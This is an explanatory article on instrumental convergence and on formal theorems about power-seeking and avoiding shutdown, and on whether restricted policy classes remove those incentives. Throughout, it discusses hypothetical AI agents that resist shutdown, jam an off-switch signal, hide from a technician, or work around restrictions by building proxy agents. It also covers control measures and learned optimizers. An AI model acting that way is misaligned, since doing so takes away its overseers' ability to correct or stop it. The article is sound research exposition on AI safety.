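# Restricted policy classes and convergent incentives to seek power

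## What is a policy class, and what are convergent incentives?

Agents with very different final goals may share incentives to avoid shutdown, gather resources, keep their options open and guard their goals against change, because doing so makes many goals easier to reach. AI safety researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. It means that an AI with a harmless-looking goal could still come into conflict with the people who run it. One proposed remedy is to restrict the AI, for example by using a small network, permitting only a short list of actions or limiting it to giving advice. But a restriction may remove the means of seeking power without removing the incentives, or vice versa.

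### States, actions and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions by interacting with an environment. For example, the system might be a robot that delivers parcels inside an office building. Its *state* at any moment consists of its position, its battery charge, the parcel it carries and whether it is on. In each state it can take certain *actions*, such as driving forward, calling the lift, handing over the parcel or docking at the charger. *Transition probabilities* describe how likely each action is to lead to each possible next state. Driving forward usually moves the robot a metre, but sometimes a chair blocks it. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens, such as 10 for a parcel that reaches the right person and 0 for everything else.

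Adding a *discount factor* gives a *Markov decision process*, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by these five elements. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. If the designers leave battery charge out of the state, this condition fails, because whether the robot stalls on the third floor then depends on how far it has already driven.

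The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. A reward of r that arrives t steps from now counts as γ^t × r, and the agent's *return* is the sum of its discounted rewards. With γ at 0.9, a delivery worth 10 that is five steps ahead counts for about 5.9; with γ at 0.99, it counts for about 9.5. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives a second interpretation, in which discounting is equivalent to a fixed chance of 1 − γ, at every step, of permanently entering a "death" state with no reward. Setting γ to 0.9 is therefore equivalent to having the robot expect a one-in-ten chance of permanent shutdown at each step.

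A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for each situation the agent observes. Reinforcement learning aims to find a policy with the highest expected return (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). Such a policy is called *optimal*.

The simplest way to represent a policy is a table with one probability for every pair of state and action. A robot with 1,000 states and 5 actions needs 5,000 entries. Such a table can hold any policy, but *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that tables offer no direct way to generalize beyond the training data. Designers therefore usually replace the table with a function, often a neural network, whose numbers are adjusted during training. The way those numbers determine a policy is called the *parameterization*. The *policy class* is the set of policies that a design or training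 process can produce. *A general class of surrogate functions for stable and efficient reinforcement learning* (2021) states that the parameterization of a system determines which policies it can represent.

A policy class with far fewer parameters than state-action pairs may leave out some policies, as *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) observes. In an extreme case, the delivery robot has a single adjustable number θ and follows the rule "go to the charger if the battery is below θ per cent, otherwise carry on with the delivery". If θ is a whole number from 0 to 100, the class contains at most 101 policies. None of them makes the robot bar a door against the technician who has come to switch it off. But setting θ to 100 keeps the robot at the charger for much of the day, so even this tiny class contains a policy that hoards electricity.

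### The instrumental convergence thesis

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These included improving themselves, protecting their goals, protecting themselves, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

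In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) considers a robot that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal, which is to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is turned off, so it rates actions that lead to its being turned off very low. More space, time, energy and matter would help with almost any goal, including chess. If somebody changed the robot's goal, its future actions would no longer serve its current one.

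The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate aims would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. For example, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent aim among people today, but they don't have a drive to do it.

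Bostrom listed five such aims: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unaltered), cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He attached conditions that readers often forget, and a restriction might work by preventing those conditions from being met. An agent has reason to preserve itself if its goal extends some way into the future, but software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular machine. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may gain little from more intelligence of its own, and one that can't easily acquire or use resources may find them not worth the effort.

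However, an agent with a modest goal won't necessarily behave modestly. Bostrom's example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as no alternative had a higher expected value.

Computer scientist Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot is a simpler example of the role of time. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is "dead", so even this errand gives it a reason to stay switched on. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) add that survival helps only until the coffee arrives, whereas goals with a broad scope support the same subgoals for much longer and on a much larger scale.

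In his lecture, Omohundro had already considered and rejected simply forbidding the unwanted behaviour. He argued that a system blocked from accessing its own machine code would treat the block as another problem to solve, and that a system given a "revulsion" to self-modification might build a proxy agent to run the modified computations. This is a serious argument about capable planners, but it applies much less to the one-number robot above, whose policy class contains no workaround.

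### Ability, incentive and disposition

Bostrom's thesis combines two claims that the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if escape were certain, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. The distinction is needed even if one rejects Thorstad's further conclusion that the leading defences of instrumental convergence fail to establish the much stronger claim that AI agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

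Any restricted system therefore raises three separate questions: whether it can seek power (*ability*), whether doing so would serve its goal (*incentive*), and whether it actually tends to do so (*disposition*). The delivery robot shows how the answers can differ.

Suppose a technician switches the robot off every evening by remote control, and the robot cannot prevent this because none of its actions affect the signal. If its goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible, staying on would still serve that goal, so it still has an incentive to avoid shutdown. That incentive would matter again if somebody fitted the robot with a radio that can jam the signal.

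If the radio stays in place but the goal changes to cover only today's parcels, all of which arrive before the technician does, the robot could still jam the signal. It would have no incentive to, because it would gain nothing by it.

The robot's disposition depends on how it was trained. If it learned by copying records of human couriers who hand in their keys without fuss at the end of a shift, it may stop without resisting even where jamming the signal would lead to more deliveries. A robot that learned from couriers who avoid their supervisor may instead avoid the technician, even if doing so serves no goal of its own.

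One also cannot infer a trained system's disposition from the reward its designers chose. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy environment in which agents were rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key per box. During training, there were more boxes than keys. When the experimenters made keys more numerous than boxes, the trained policy still collected keys competently, even though most of them had no box left to open.

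Much confusion comes from treating evidence about one of the three as evidence about another. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the difference with the reinforcement-learning agents of its day. It attributes their failure to resist shutdown to their inability to learn such complex sequences of actions. Optimal policies for most goals would still have favoured survival, so this kind of safety lasts only until agents can learn those sequences.

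In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in more detail the conditions for AI systems to "go rogue", meaning to seek or keep power in harmful and unintended ways. The agency prerequisites are that the system can search over plans and choose among them, that a planning process actually drives its behaviour in the case at hand, that it carries its plans through, and that its search includes a rogue option. The motivation prerequisites are that the system cares at least a little about outcomes in the world, and cares about them over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. For example, a system with a coding task due in ten minutes might do the task better with a lot of stolen computing power, but it may not have time to steal it.

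Carlsmith thinks the incentive prerequisites often get too little analysis, and admits to having left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in some earlier work. Going rogue has to beat the system's best alternative overall, so it isn't enough to show that some part of the system's motivation favours power. That comparison depends on the chance of success, the value of the power won, the system's aversion to what it must do along the way, its aversion to failure, and how good the alternative already is.

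As a rough illustration, suppose the robot's rogue option is to hide from the technician, and that outcomes are measured in deliveries. Hiding successfully is worth 10, less 2 for the rules the robot breaks. Failure is worth −20, because the company scraps robots that hide, and complying is worth 3. If p is the chance of success, hiding is better only when 8p − 20(1 − p) is greater than 3, which means p must be above about 82 per cent. At even odds the robot has *an* incentive to hide, since a night of extra deliveries would serve its goal, but it has no *overall* incentive to do so.

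The same calculation shows that ability and incentive are not fully independent. Locking the doors lowers p, and if p is low enough, hiding is no longer worth the risk. Carlsmith calls measures like this "option control" and measures that shape what the system cares about "motivation control". He expects real safety to depend on a mixture of the two. The classic argument for expecting AI takeover assumes a system so powerful that it would almost certainly succeed by many different routes. The risk of failure then hardly matters, so even a weak preference for the results of takeover can make the attempt worthwhile.

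### The kinds of restriction

Proposals for restricted AI systems differ in which of these conditions they attack.

- A limit on parameters leaves the system with so few adjustable numbers that its policy class excludes many conceivable policies.
- A limit on actions removes particular moves, such as sending radio signals, from everything the system can do.
- An advice-only role, often under the name *tool AI*, has the system compute and display answers or plans while people take all the action.
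- *Consequence-invariant training* ensures that the effects of deploying a model's outputs never influence which model the training process selects.
- Short or weak search confines planning to a brief, fixed period, or has the system accept a reasonably good action instead of hunting for the best one.

Carlsmith thinks people could probably get a large amount of useful intellectual work from AIs that lack one or more of the prerequisites. But there is a commercial incentive to build AIs that have them, since a good artificial employee plans, follows through and cares about results. Some of the prerequisites could also arise unintentionally, even in a model trained only to predict the next piece of text.

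### Two meanings of "parameter"

In most writing on machine learning, a policy's parameters are its network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does in each situation. Turner and Tadepalli instead use "parameters" to mean the input that sets the goal of a decision procedure or training process. Both are written as θ, so the two meanings are easy to confuse.

Suppose the robot's designers value a parcel for the legal department at 10, one for the laboratory at 5 and one for the kitchen at 0. Training uses these three numbers, the goal setting, to produce a policy, which might be a network with two million weights. The designers could cut the network to two thousand weights without changing the goal setting, or swap the values for legal and kitchen without changing the network's size. Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure *retargetable* when rearranging the goal setting, as in that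 swap, can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. One of their examples is a rule that takes a single whole number from 1 to 6 and uses no network.

"Parametrically retargetable" describes how a procedure responds to changes of goal. Having few weights affects this response only indirectly, when the network is too small to represent the behaviour that a new goal requires.

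## What do the power-seeking theorems require of the available policies?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence in ordinary prose. Several researchers have since turned parts of the argument into theorems, which count goals to show that, in certain environments, staying on is the better choice for more goals than shutting down is. The proofs rely on assumptions about what the agent can do, which goals its designers might give it, and whether changing its goal would change its behaviour. Restricting an AI can break any of these assumptions. The theorems would then give no grounds for expecting the system to seek power, though it might still do so for some other reason, because their conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

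### Power as average optimal value

In a Markov decision process, the *optimal value* of a state is the highest expected return that any policy can get from there under a given reward function. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) averages this value over many reward functions to measure power, following philosophers who define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals.

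The plain average has two defects. It includes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which the agent can't influence, and it tends to grow without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the current reward and rescale the rest:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s, R(s) is the reward for being there, and the average runs over reward functions.

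The main example is a small world in which the agent can move to a left-hand room, a right-hand room or permanent shutdown. The right-hand room has two spots, and the agent can settle in either. The left-hand room also has two, but the agent can settle in only one; it can visit the other and come back. Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent gets a single draw, so the power of that state is 1/2. In the right-hand room it can have the better of two draws, which is 2/3 on average. The left-hand room is in between, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

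### What "most reward functions" means

These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. If every reward function considered rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by comparing each reward function with its rearrangements. A *permutation* of a reward function keeps the same list of rewards but changes which state gets which, and the set of all its permutations is its *orbit*. "Most reward functions favour right over left" means that in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour right as strictly favour left. So "most" can mean as little as half, ignoring ties.

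The proof uses a symmetry between the two rooms. Swapping the labels of matching spots turns every pattern of visits possible in the left-hand room into one possible in the right-hand room. The right-hand room also allows the agent to settle in the second spot, which has no counterpart on the left. In the terms of the theorem, the options on the right *contain a copy* of the options on the left. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of matching spots makes right strictly better. Every left-favouring reward function therefore has its own right-favouring partner, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

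This result holds at every discount factor, but few environments have such an exact symmetry, and irregular randomness in the outcomes of actions can break it. Another theorem has weaker requirements and covers agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, for which only the place they end up matters. If such an agent could settle in at least two places other than shutdown, more reward functions favour ending up in one of those places than in shutdown. On its way there, the agent can pass through an ordinary resting place, such as the middle of a room, but it must avoid shutdown altogether because it can't leave. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings open.

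Because power is an average over reward functions rather than a count of them, the action that leads to more power may not be optimal for most of them. For example, Turner and colleagues give an environment in which seeking power is a detour under most reward functions.

The theorems assume that the agent can use any deterministic policy, which is a rule that assigns one action to each state. The delivery robot, with 1,000 states and 5 actions, has 5^1000 such policies. The symmetry depends on which visits this full set makes possible. If the policy class left out every policy that settles in the second spot on the right, neither room would have an advantage. The theorems also assume that the agent picks the best policy in the set and observes the whole state, and that the number of states is finite. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold in less idealized cases but did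 not prove it.

### Retargetable procedures

Because trained agents are rarely optimal, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality and ask how a decision procedure's choice changes when someone rearranges its goal parameters. In their first example, Pac-Man can die to a nearby ghost or escape and eat one of two fruits. The parameters give each of these three outcomes a utility. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned in six ways, which together make up one orbit.

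| Goal setting | Ghost | Fruit 1 | Fruit 2 | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| u, swapping ghost and fruit 1 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Fruit 1 |
| u, swapping ghost and fruit 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Fruit 2 |
| v | 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| v, swapping ghost and fruit 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Fruit 1 |
| v, swapping ghost and fruit 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 | Fruit 2 |

Two of the six settings make death the best outcome. Each of those two has two variants that make escape best, and all four variants are different.

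To generalize this, let A be the smaller set of outcomes (death) and B the larger (the fruits). A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if one permutation always reverses a preference for A. That is, whenever the procedure is more likely to choose A than B under a goal setting θ, it is more likely to choose B than A under the permuted θ. A procedure is *n-fold retargetable* if n permutations meet the following conditions for every θ in an orbit that favours A:

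1. Each permutation turns θ into a setting that favours B.
2. Each permuted setting belongs to the set of allowed goal settings.
3. Different permutations never produce the same setting, even if they start from different A-favouring settings.

The theorem then follows by counting. If k of the goal settings in an orbit favour A, applying one of the permutations to them gives k settings that are allowed and favour B. These are all distinct, because a permutation never sends two settings to the same place. Each further permutation gives k more, and condition 3 ensures that none of them repeats an earlier one, so the n permutations together give n × k settings that favour B. At least n times as many settings therefore favour B as favour A, and at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit either favours B or is indifferent. For Pac-Man, k and n are both 2, which is why the table has four fruit rows.

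The count doesn't depend on the agent maximizing utility. An agent that minimizes utility also escapes the ghost in four of the six cases. An agent that chooses at random but strongly favours higher utilities does the same with high probability. Turner and Tadepalli show that the same holds for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, provided the larger set contains n copies of the smaller. This covers satisficers, which pick at random among good-enough outcomes, and some quantilizers, which pick at random from the best fraction of outcomes.

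Some procedures qualify without having anything like a goal. The rule that takes a whole number from 1 to 6 leads to death on 1 and to escape on the other five, so it is five-fold retargetable by swapping 1 with each of the others. A procedure that picks one of the three fates by rolling a die qualifies trivially because it never favours death, so there is no preference to reverse.

By contrast, a procedure that Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn" always chooses the ghost. Rearranging the utilities never changes its choice, so it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Even a network with a trillion weights could be stubborn about shutdown, as long as its behaviour at that point didn't depend on the goal setting.

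Designers can also avoid the power-seeking conclusion by breaking condition 2. If they use only goal settings that rank the ghost highest, the allowed set contains only u and v from the table and excludes the four settings that favour escape. Even a perfect optimizer would then go to the ghost every time. A single setting can also break the condition. If all the utilities are zero, rearranging them changes nothing, so a procedure that favours A in that case can't be retargetable over any set that includes the all-zero setting.

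### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure in which the player explores a temple full of deadly traps and collects items such as keys and swords. Points are scarce, which makes the game notoriously hard for learning algorithms. Here, retargetability is a property of the training process, which turns a reward function into a policy, while power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy.

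The first example is the player's first action, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. A is "down" and B is the other four. A procedure that takes the action with the highest immediate reward is four-fold retargetable, because swapping the reward for "down" with that of any other action changes its choice. So is a simple learner that tries actions over 100 trials and then sticks with the one that seemed best. If it explores at random a fraction ε of the time, its chance of never trying the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)^100, or about 8 per cent when ε is 0.1.

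A decision procedure can be retargetable over actions without tending to seek power. Suppose climbing down were the only way to survive. The greedy procedure would still choose something else under most assignments of reward to actions, and the agent would die. A procedure that chose between final outcomes would climb down under most assignments of reward to outcomes, because surviving makes more outcomes reachable.

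The next step is to base the reward on the screen after 1,000 moves. A player who leaves the first room can reach far more screens than one who stays, because leaving gives access to more rooms, item combinations and scores. If a reward function can give any number to any screen, an optimizer is n-fold retargetable towards leaving the first room, where n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. If anything, this analysis undercounts how often the player leaves, since a player can also leave, come back and end on a screen that didn't require leaving.

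Designers would never write a reward function with a separate number for every screen, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider one with four coefficients, which set the value of each key, sword, torch and amulet the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while one who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's value with that of each other item gives three permutations, so when the coefficients are positive, an optimizer is three-fold retargetable towards leaving. Using only four coefficients reduces n from a huge number to 3, but the tendency to leave remains.

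A real training process also has to discover what lies outside the first room. DQN, a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero on this game in published tests, which means it never picked up the key in that room. All the other items are outside, and getting out requires the key. DQN therefore receives zero reward whatever values the designers give the four items. Changing those values can't change what it learns, so DQN is not retargetable away from the first room. It is in effect a stubborn procedure, but only because it explores badly.

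Now suppose an algorithm can explore three more rooms and finds a sword there. If it trains a policy that stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, or the policy would leave to get the sword. Swapping the two values would then make the trained policy leave. An ideal optimizer would leave in either case to get both items, and it would also count as retargetable because it does not favor staying. Go-Explore, a later algorithm built to remember promising places and return to them, can probably explore much more of the level, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable.

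### Are more useful training methods more retargetable?

Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this comparison that more impressive training methods will tend to be more retargetable. A method that can only produce room-cleaning agents is less useful than one that can produce an agent for whatever task its designers reward. If they are right, the kind of safety that DQN has would diminish as training methods improve.

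The argument is plausible as far as exploration goes. A method that can't find an outcome can't train an agent to pursue it, and people will pay for methods that find more outcomes. But the evidence is a comparison of algorithms on one game, based on reasoning about which items each algorithm could reach, not on retraining them with rearranged rewards.

More importantly, a method can be useful without being retargetable in every respect. A delivery company wants to redirect its robot from the legal department to the kitchen, but has no use for a goal that makes the robot evade the technician. A training process could respond to every change in the value of parcels and still produce a robot that stops on request. But shutdown sometimes means fewer deliveries, and a process that is good at finding whatever earns reward will then find evasion too, unless its designers reward stopping or otherwise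 train against evasion. The speculation is therefore more convincing about what strong methods *could* produce than about what careful designers would get from them.

A trained agent may also pursue something other than its reward, like the agents that kept collecting keys when there were no boxes left to open. Turner and Tadepalli's forecast about real-world agents therefore needs the further assumption that highly capable agents develop internal goals and that different rewards would produce different goals.

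### The four-outcome world

A smaller example lets us calculate the effect of each assumption exactly. In the *four-outcome world*, the agent starts at s0 and chooses L or R at each step until it reaches one of four end states.

| State | L leads to | R leads to |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | off | s1 |
| s1 | B | s2 |
| s2 | C | D |

The outcome "off" is shutdown, and only an agent that stays on can reach B, C or D. The reward for each end state is drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1. The states on the way give no reward. A *patient* agent doesn't discount, so a reward at D counts as much as the same reward at "off". An *unrestricted* agent can use any of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 deterministic policies.

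A patient, unrestricted optimizer goes to the end state with the highest reward. The four rewards come from the same distribution and ties have probability zero, so each end state has a 1/4 chance of being the best. The optimizer therefore chooses "off" for a quarter of reward functions and avoids it for the other three-quarters.

The theorem gives the same answer. Four different rewards have 24 arrangements, and six of those put the highest reward on "off". Swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for B, C or D gives three permutations, so the optimizer is three-fold retargetable and the other 18 arrangements favour staying on. This argument requires only that every arrangement be equally likely, so the rewards don't have to be uniform or even independent. Turner and Tadepalli obtain the same fraction for the world with two rooms, where Turner and colleagues had shown only that at least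 half of each orbit favours avoiding shutdown.

Choosing R at s0 also counts as seeking power in the sense of the theorems, because the best reachable reward averages 1/2 at s1, where three outcomes remain, and 0 at "off", where only one does.

Four of the eight policies choose L at s0 and so end at "off", two end at B, one at C and one at D. A policy picked at random would therefore avoid shutdown only half the time. The three-quarters figure comes from choosing the best policy for each goal from a class that can reach every outcome. It also depends on the goals. If the designers always set the reward for "off" to 1, the same optimizer never has a reason to avoid it.

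### From counting goals to predicting trained systems

If three-quarters of reward functions favor avoiding shutdown, it doesn't follow that a trained system has a three-quarters chance of avoiding it. Turner and colleagues note that their use of "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although designers may be much more likely to specify some members than others. They answer that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under the theorem's conditions. People do have other information, since designers try to choose good rewards, but it may be hard to find members of the orbit that don't encourage the bad kinds of power-seeking.

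Thorstad thinks this concedes too little. Thorstad calls facts about rearranged values "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has and not on permutations of them. Suppose you can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and you value these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange the numbers, 18 give a crime the highest value. The arithmetic is the same as in the four-outcome world, but it would be odd to conclude that you are lucky not to be a criminal, because your upbringing didn't assign your values at random. Thorstad argues that an intelligent agent with some capacity to learn values, trained in reasonably well-chosen environments, wouldn't get its values at random either.

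The objection rules out inferring a forecast directly from the count. How reassuring it is depends on how reliably training instils the intended values, especially in situations that training didn't cover. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) take training into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. Under some further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation.

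Suppose training in the four-outcome world always starts at s1 and teaches the agent that D, the best of the three outcomes there, is worth 0.9. Training never involves "off", so the training rewards are compatible with goals that put any value on it. If the agent's value for "off" is drawn at random from −1 to 1, it exceeds 0.9 only 5 per cent of the time. The agent now avoids shutdown with probability 95 per cent, up from 75, because it has learned that staying on leads to something good. But if training also starts at s0 and teaches the agent that "off" is worth 1, no compatible goal gives it a reason to choose R there.

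The result's weak point is that it treats the learned goal as a random draw from the goals compatible with the training data. Training methods favour some ways of generalizing over others, and an agent that had learned to stop on request in a thousand situations might well do so in the next. The set of compatible goals doesn't determine how probable each goal is. Still, the result improves on simply counting goals, because it shows that the danger lies in choices about shutdown that the training data leave open.

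### Which outcomes should one count?

The theorems also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. The agent can move around inside it, doing harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of everything available elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the four-outcome world, replacing "off" with nine separate idle states would reduce the share of reward functions that favour staying active from 3/4 to 3/12.

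Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, the problem has an easy fix. If a sophisticated agent would see that the idle states are all much the same and value them alike, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour, including in the original argument that it would avoid shutdown.

The second answer is surely right, and the four-coefficient version of Montezuma's Revenge suggests how a defender of the theorems could accept it. That version counts inventories, so a million screens that show the same items get the same reward. Likewise, a million slightly different ways of counting sheep would count as one. But somebody then has to decide which features of the world the agent's goals depend on. The theorems can't determine this, and for a real system the answer depends partly on the interface through which it acts and observes.

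Thorstad also objects, correctly, that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. An agent with more power, in the sense of the theorems, is better able to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit people or save the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power takes it away from other agents.

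### When does power predict a choice?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) makes weaker assumptions about goals. The agent works through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome and maximizes expected utility. Its utilities are drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utility functions and gives zero probability to complete indifference. From a given point in the tree, the agent can bring about any of a set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes. More power means a larger set of lotteries, and Tarsney considers several meanings of "larger".

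If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival is usually more powerful than destruction in at least the first sense, because a surviving agent could always do nothing. But real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so one option rarely offers everything that another does.

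Relaxing the definition to allow relabelled outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do, makes more positions comparable but weakens the conclusion. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes. Going up yields a lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so the lower branch counts as having the same option plus one more. Yet the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second to the first. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra option does not raise the chance that the agent goes down.

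Some options can't be ranked by how much power they give agents in general, because the ranking depends on what the agent wants. In a four-outcome version of another of Tarsney's examples, the agent can either eliminate one outcome, leaving the others with a chance of 1/3 each, or boost one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, gets an expected utility of 1 from eliminating the bad outcome and 5/6 from boosting a good one. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 from eliminating one of the others and 1/2 from boosting the outcome it wants.

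The theory is most informative about agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power serves almost any goal at least as well as the alternatives, so most agents will be tempted to seek it unless doing so would require great sacrifice or their prospects without it are already excellent. When many agents compete and even the strongest can't hope for such power, knowing that power is generally useful may tell us little about what a particular agent will do. Tarsney also stresses that the argument doesn't show that real AI systems have random goals, and that an agent might simply dislike seeking power. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. For example, if everyone at a table would accept any suggestion about pizza toppings, each person has absolute power over the pizza.

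## Do policies with few parameters escape the incentive?

Giving a policy fewer parameters weakens its incentive to avoid shutdown only if the agent can then reach fewer of the outcomes that make staying on worthwhile. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how many of those outcomes the agent can reach, because a single integer parameter can be enough to reach everything an unrestricted agent can. Training a few parameters can also change how a network with billions of others behaves.

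### Reachable outcomes

In the four-outcome world, an unrestricted optimizer avoids "off" for three-quarters of reward functions. Suppose instead that the agent must take the same action in every state. This leaves two policies: always L, which ends at "off", and always R, which ends at D. The agent now avoids "off" for only half of reward functions, those that rank D above "off".

The restriction also lowers the average reward the agent can achieve. The highest of n independent rewards, each uniform between −1 and 1, averages (n − 1)/(n + 1). That is 3/5 for an agent that can choose among all four outcomes and 1/3 for one that can choose between two.

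The rule could instead be "press R k times, then L", where k is a whole number from 0 to 3. Setting k to 0 leads to "off", 1 to B, 2 to C and 3 to D. This class has one parameter and half as many policies as the unrestricted class, but it reaches every outcome, so the share goes back up to 3/4.

| Policy class | Policies | Reachable outcomes | Share of reward functions for which the best policy avoids "off" | Average best reward |
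|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action everywhere | 2 | off, D | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Free choice at s0, same action at s1 and s2 | 4 | off, B, D | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| R k times, then L | 4 | off, B, C, D | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| R at s0, free choice afterwards | 4 | B, C, D | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any deterministic policy | 8 | off, B, C, D | 3/4 | 3/5 |

Three of these classes contain four policies each, yet their shares are 2/3, 3/4 and 1. If a patient optimizer can reach "off" and m other outcomes, it avoids "off" for m/(m + 1) of reward functions, however many policies lead to each outcome. A restriction can also backfire. An agent that must start with R can't shut down, even when its reward function ranks "off" highest and so gives it no incentive to stay on.

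Randomizing changes the count again. Suppose the agent presses R with the same probability p in every state. If B is worth 1 and everything else −1, neither "always L" nor "always R" reaches B. The best setting is p = 1/2, which reaches B a quarter of the time and avoids "off" half the time. In general, some p above zero is better than certain shutdown whenever B or D is worth more than "off", which holds for two-thirds of reward functions.

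A policy's parameter count does not measure which behaviors the parameters can select. The delivery robot's single parameter sets its charging threshold, but it could instead select one of 101 programs that engineers had written. If program 40 made the robot hide from the technician, the robot would have a new way to avoid shutdown while still having only one parameter.

### Can a small policy contain a search?

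A fixed program can avoid only the kinds of shutdown that its programmers or its training covered, but a policy that searches for good plans while it runs could find ways around others. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers when training would produce such a policy, which it calls a "mesa-optimizer". A plainer term is *learned optimizer*, meaning a trained model that itself searches for actions or plans that score well on some objective, which may differ from the one its designers trained it on.

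Some small policies don't search, so they can't be learned optimizers. A lookup table just stores a separate answer for every input, and a few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. On harder tasks, however, a tight limit on size could favour search, because a search procedure is a compressed description of all the behaviour it produces.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. If it has 1,000 junctions, each with two exits, a list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits, and a maze twice as long needs a list twice as long. But a program that explores until it finds the way out has the same length for every maze. A training process that favours short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it only ever sees one maze.

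Varied environments have a similar effect, which Hubinger and colleagues describe with a simple model. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend, and the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Producing a model that can do x bits of its own search costs f(x) bits. Training splits the rest among the N situations, so the total for each situation is

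(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best x is 1, so the trained model's own search supplies 1 bit out of 500.5. With 20 situations, the best x is 10, out of a total of 55. With 100, the best choice puts all of P into search, which gives each situation about 32 bits, compared with 10 from ready-made rules alone. Hubinger and colleagues say that their mathematical model makes many questionable simplifications.

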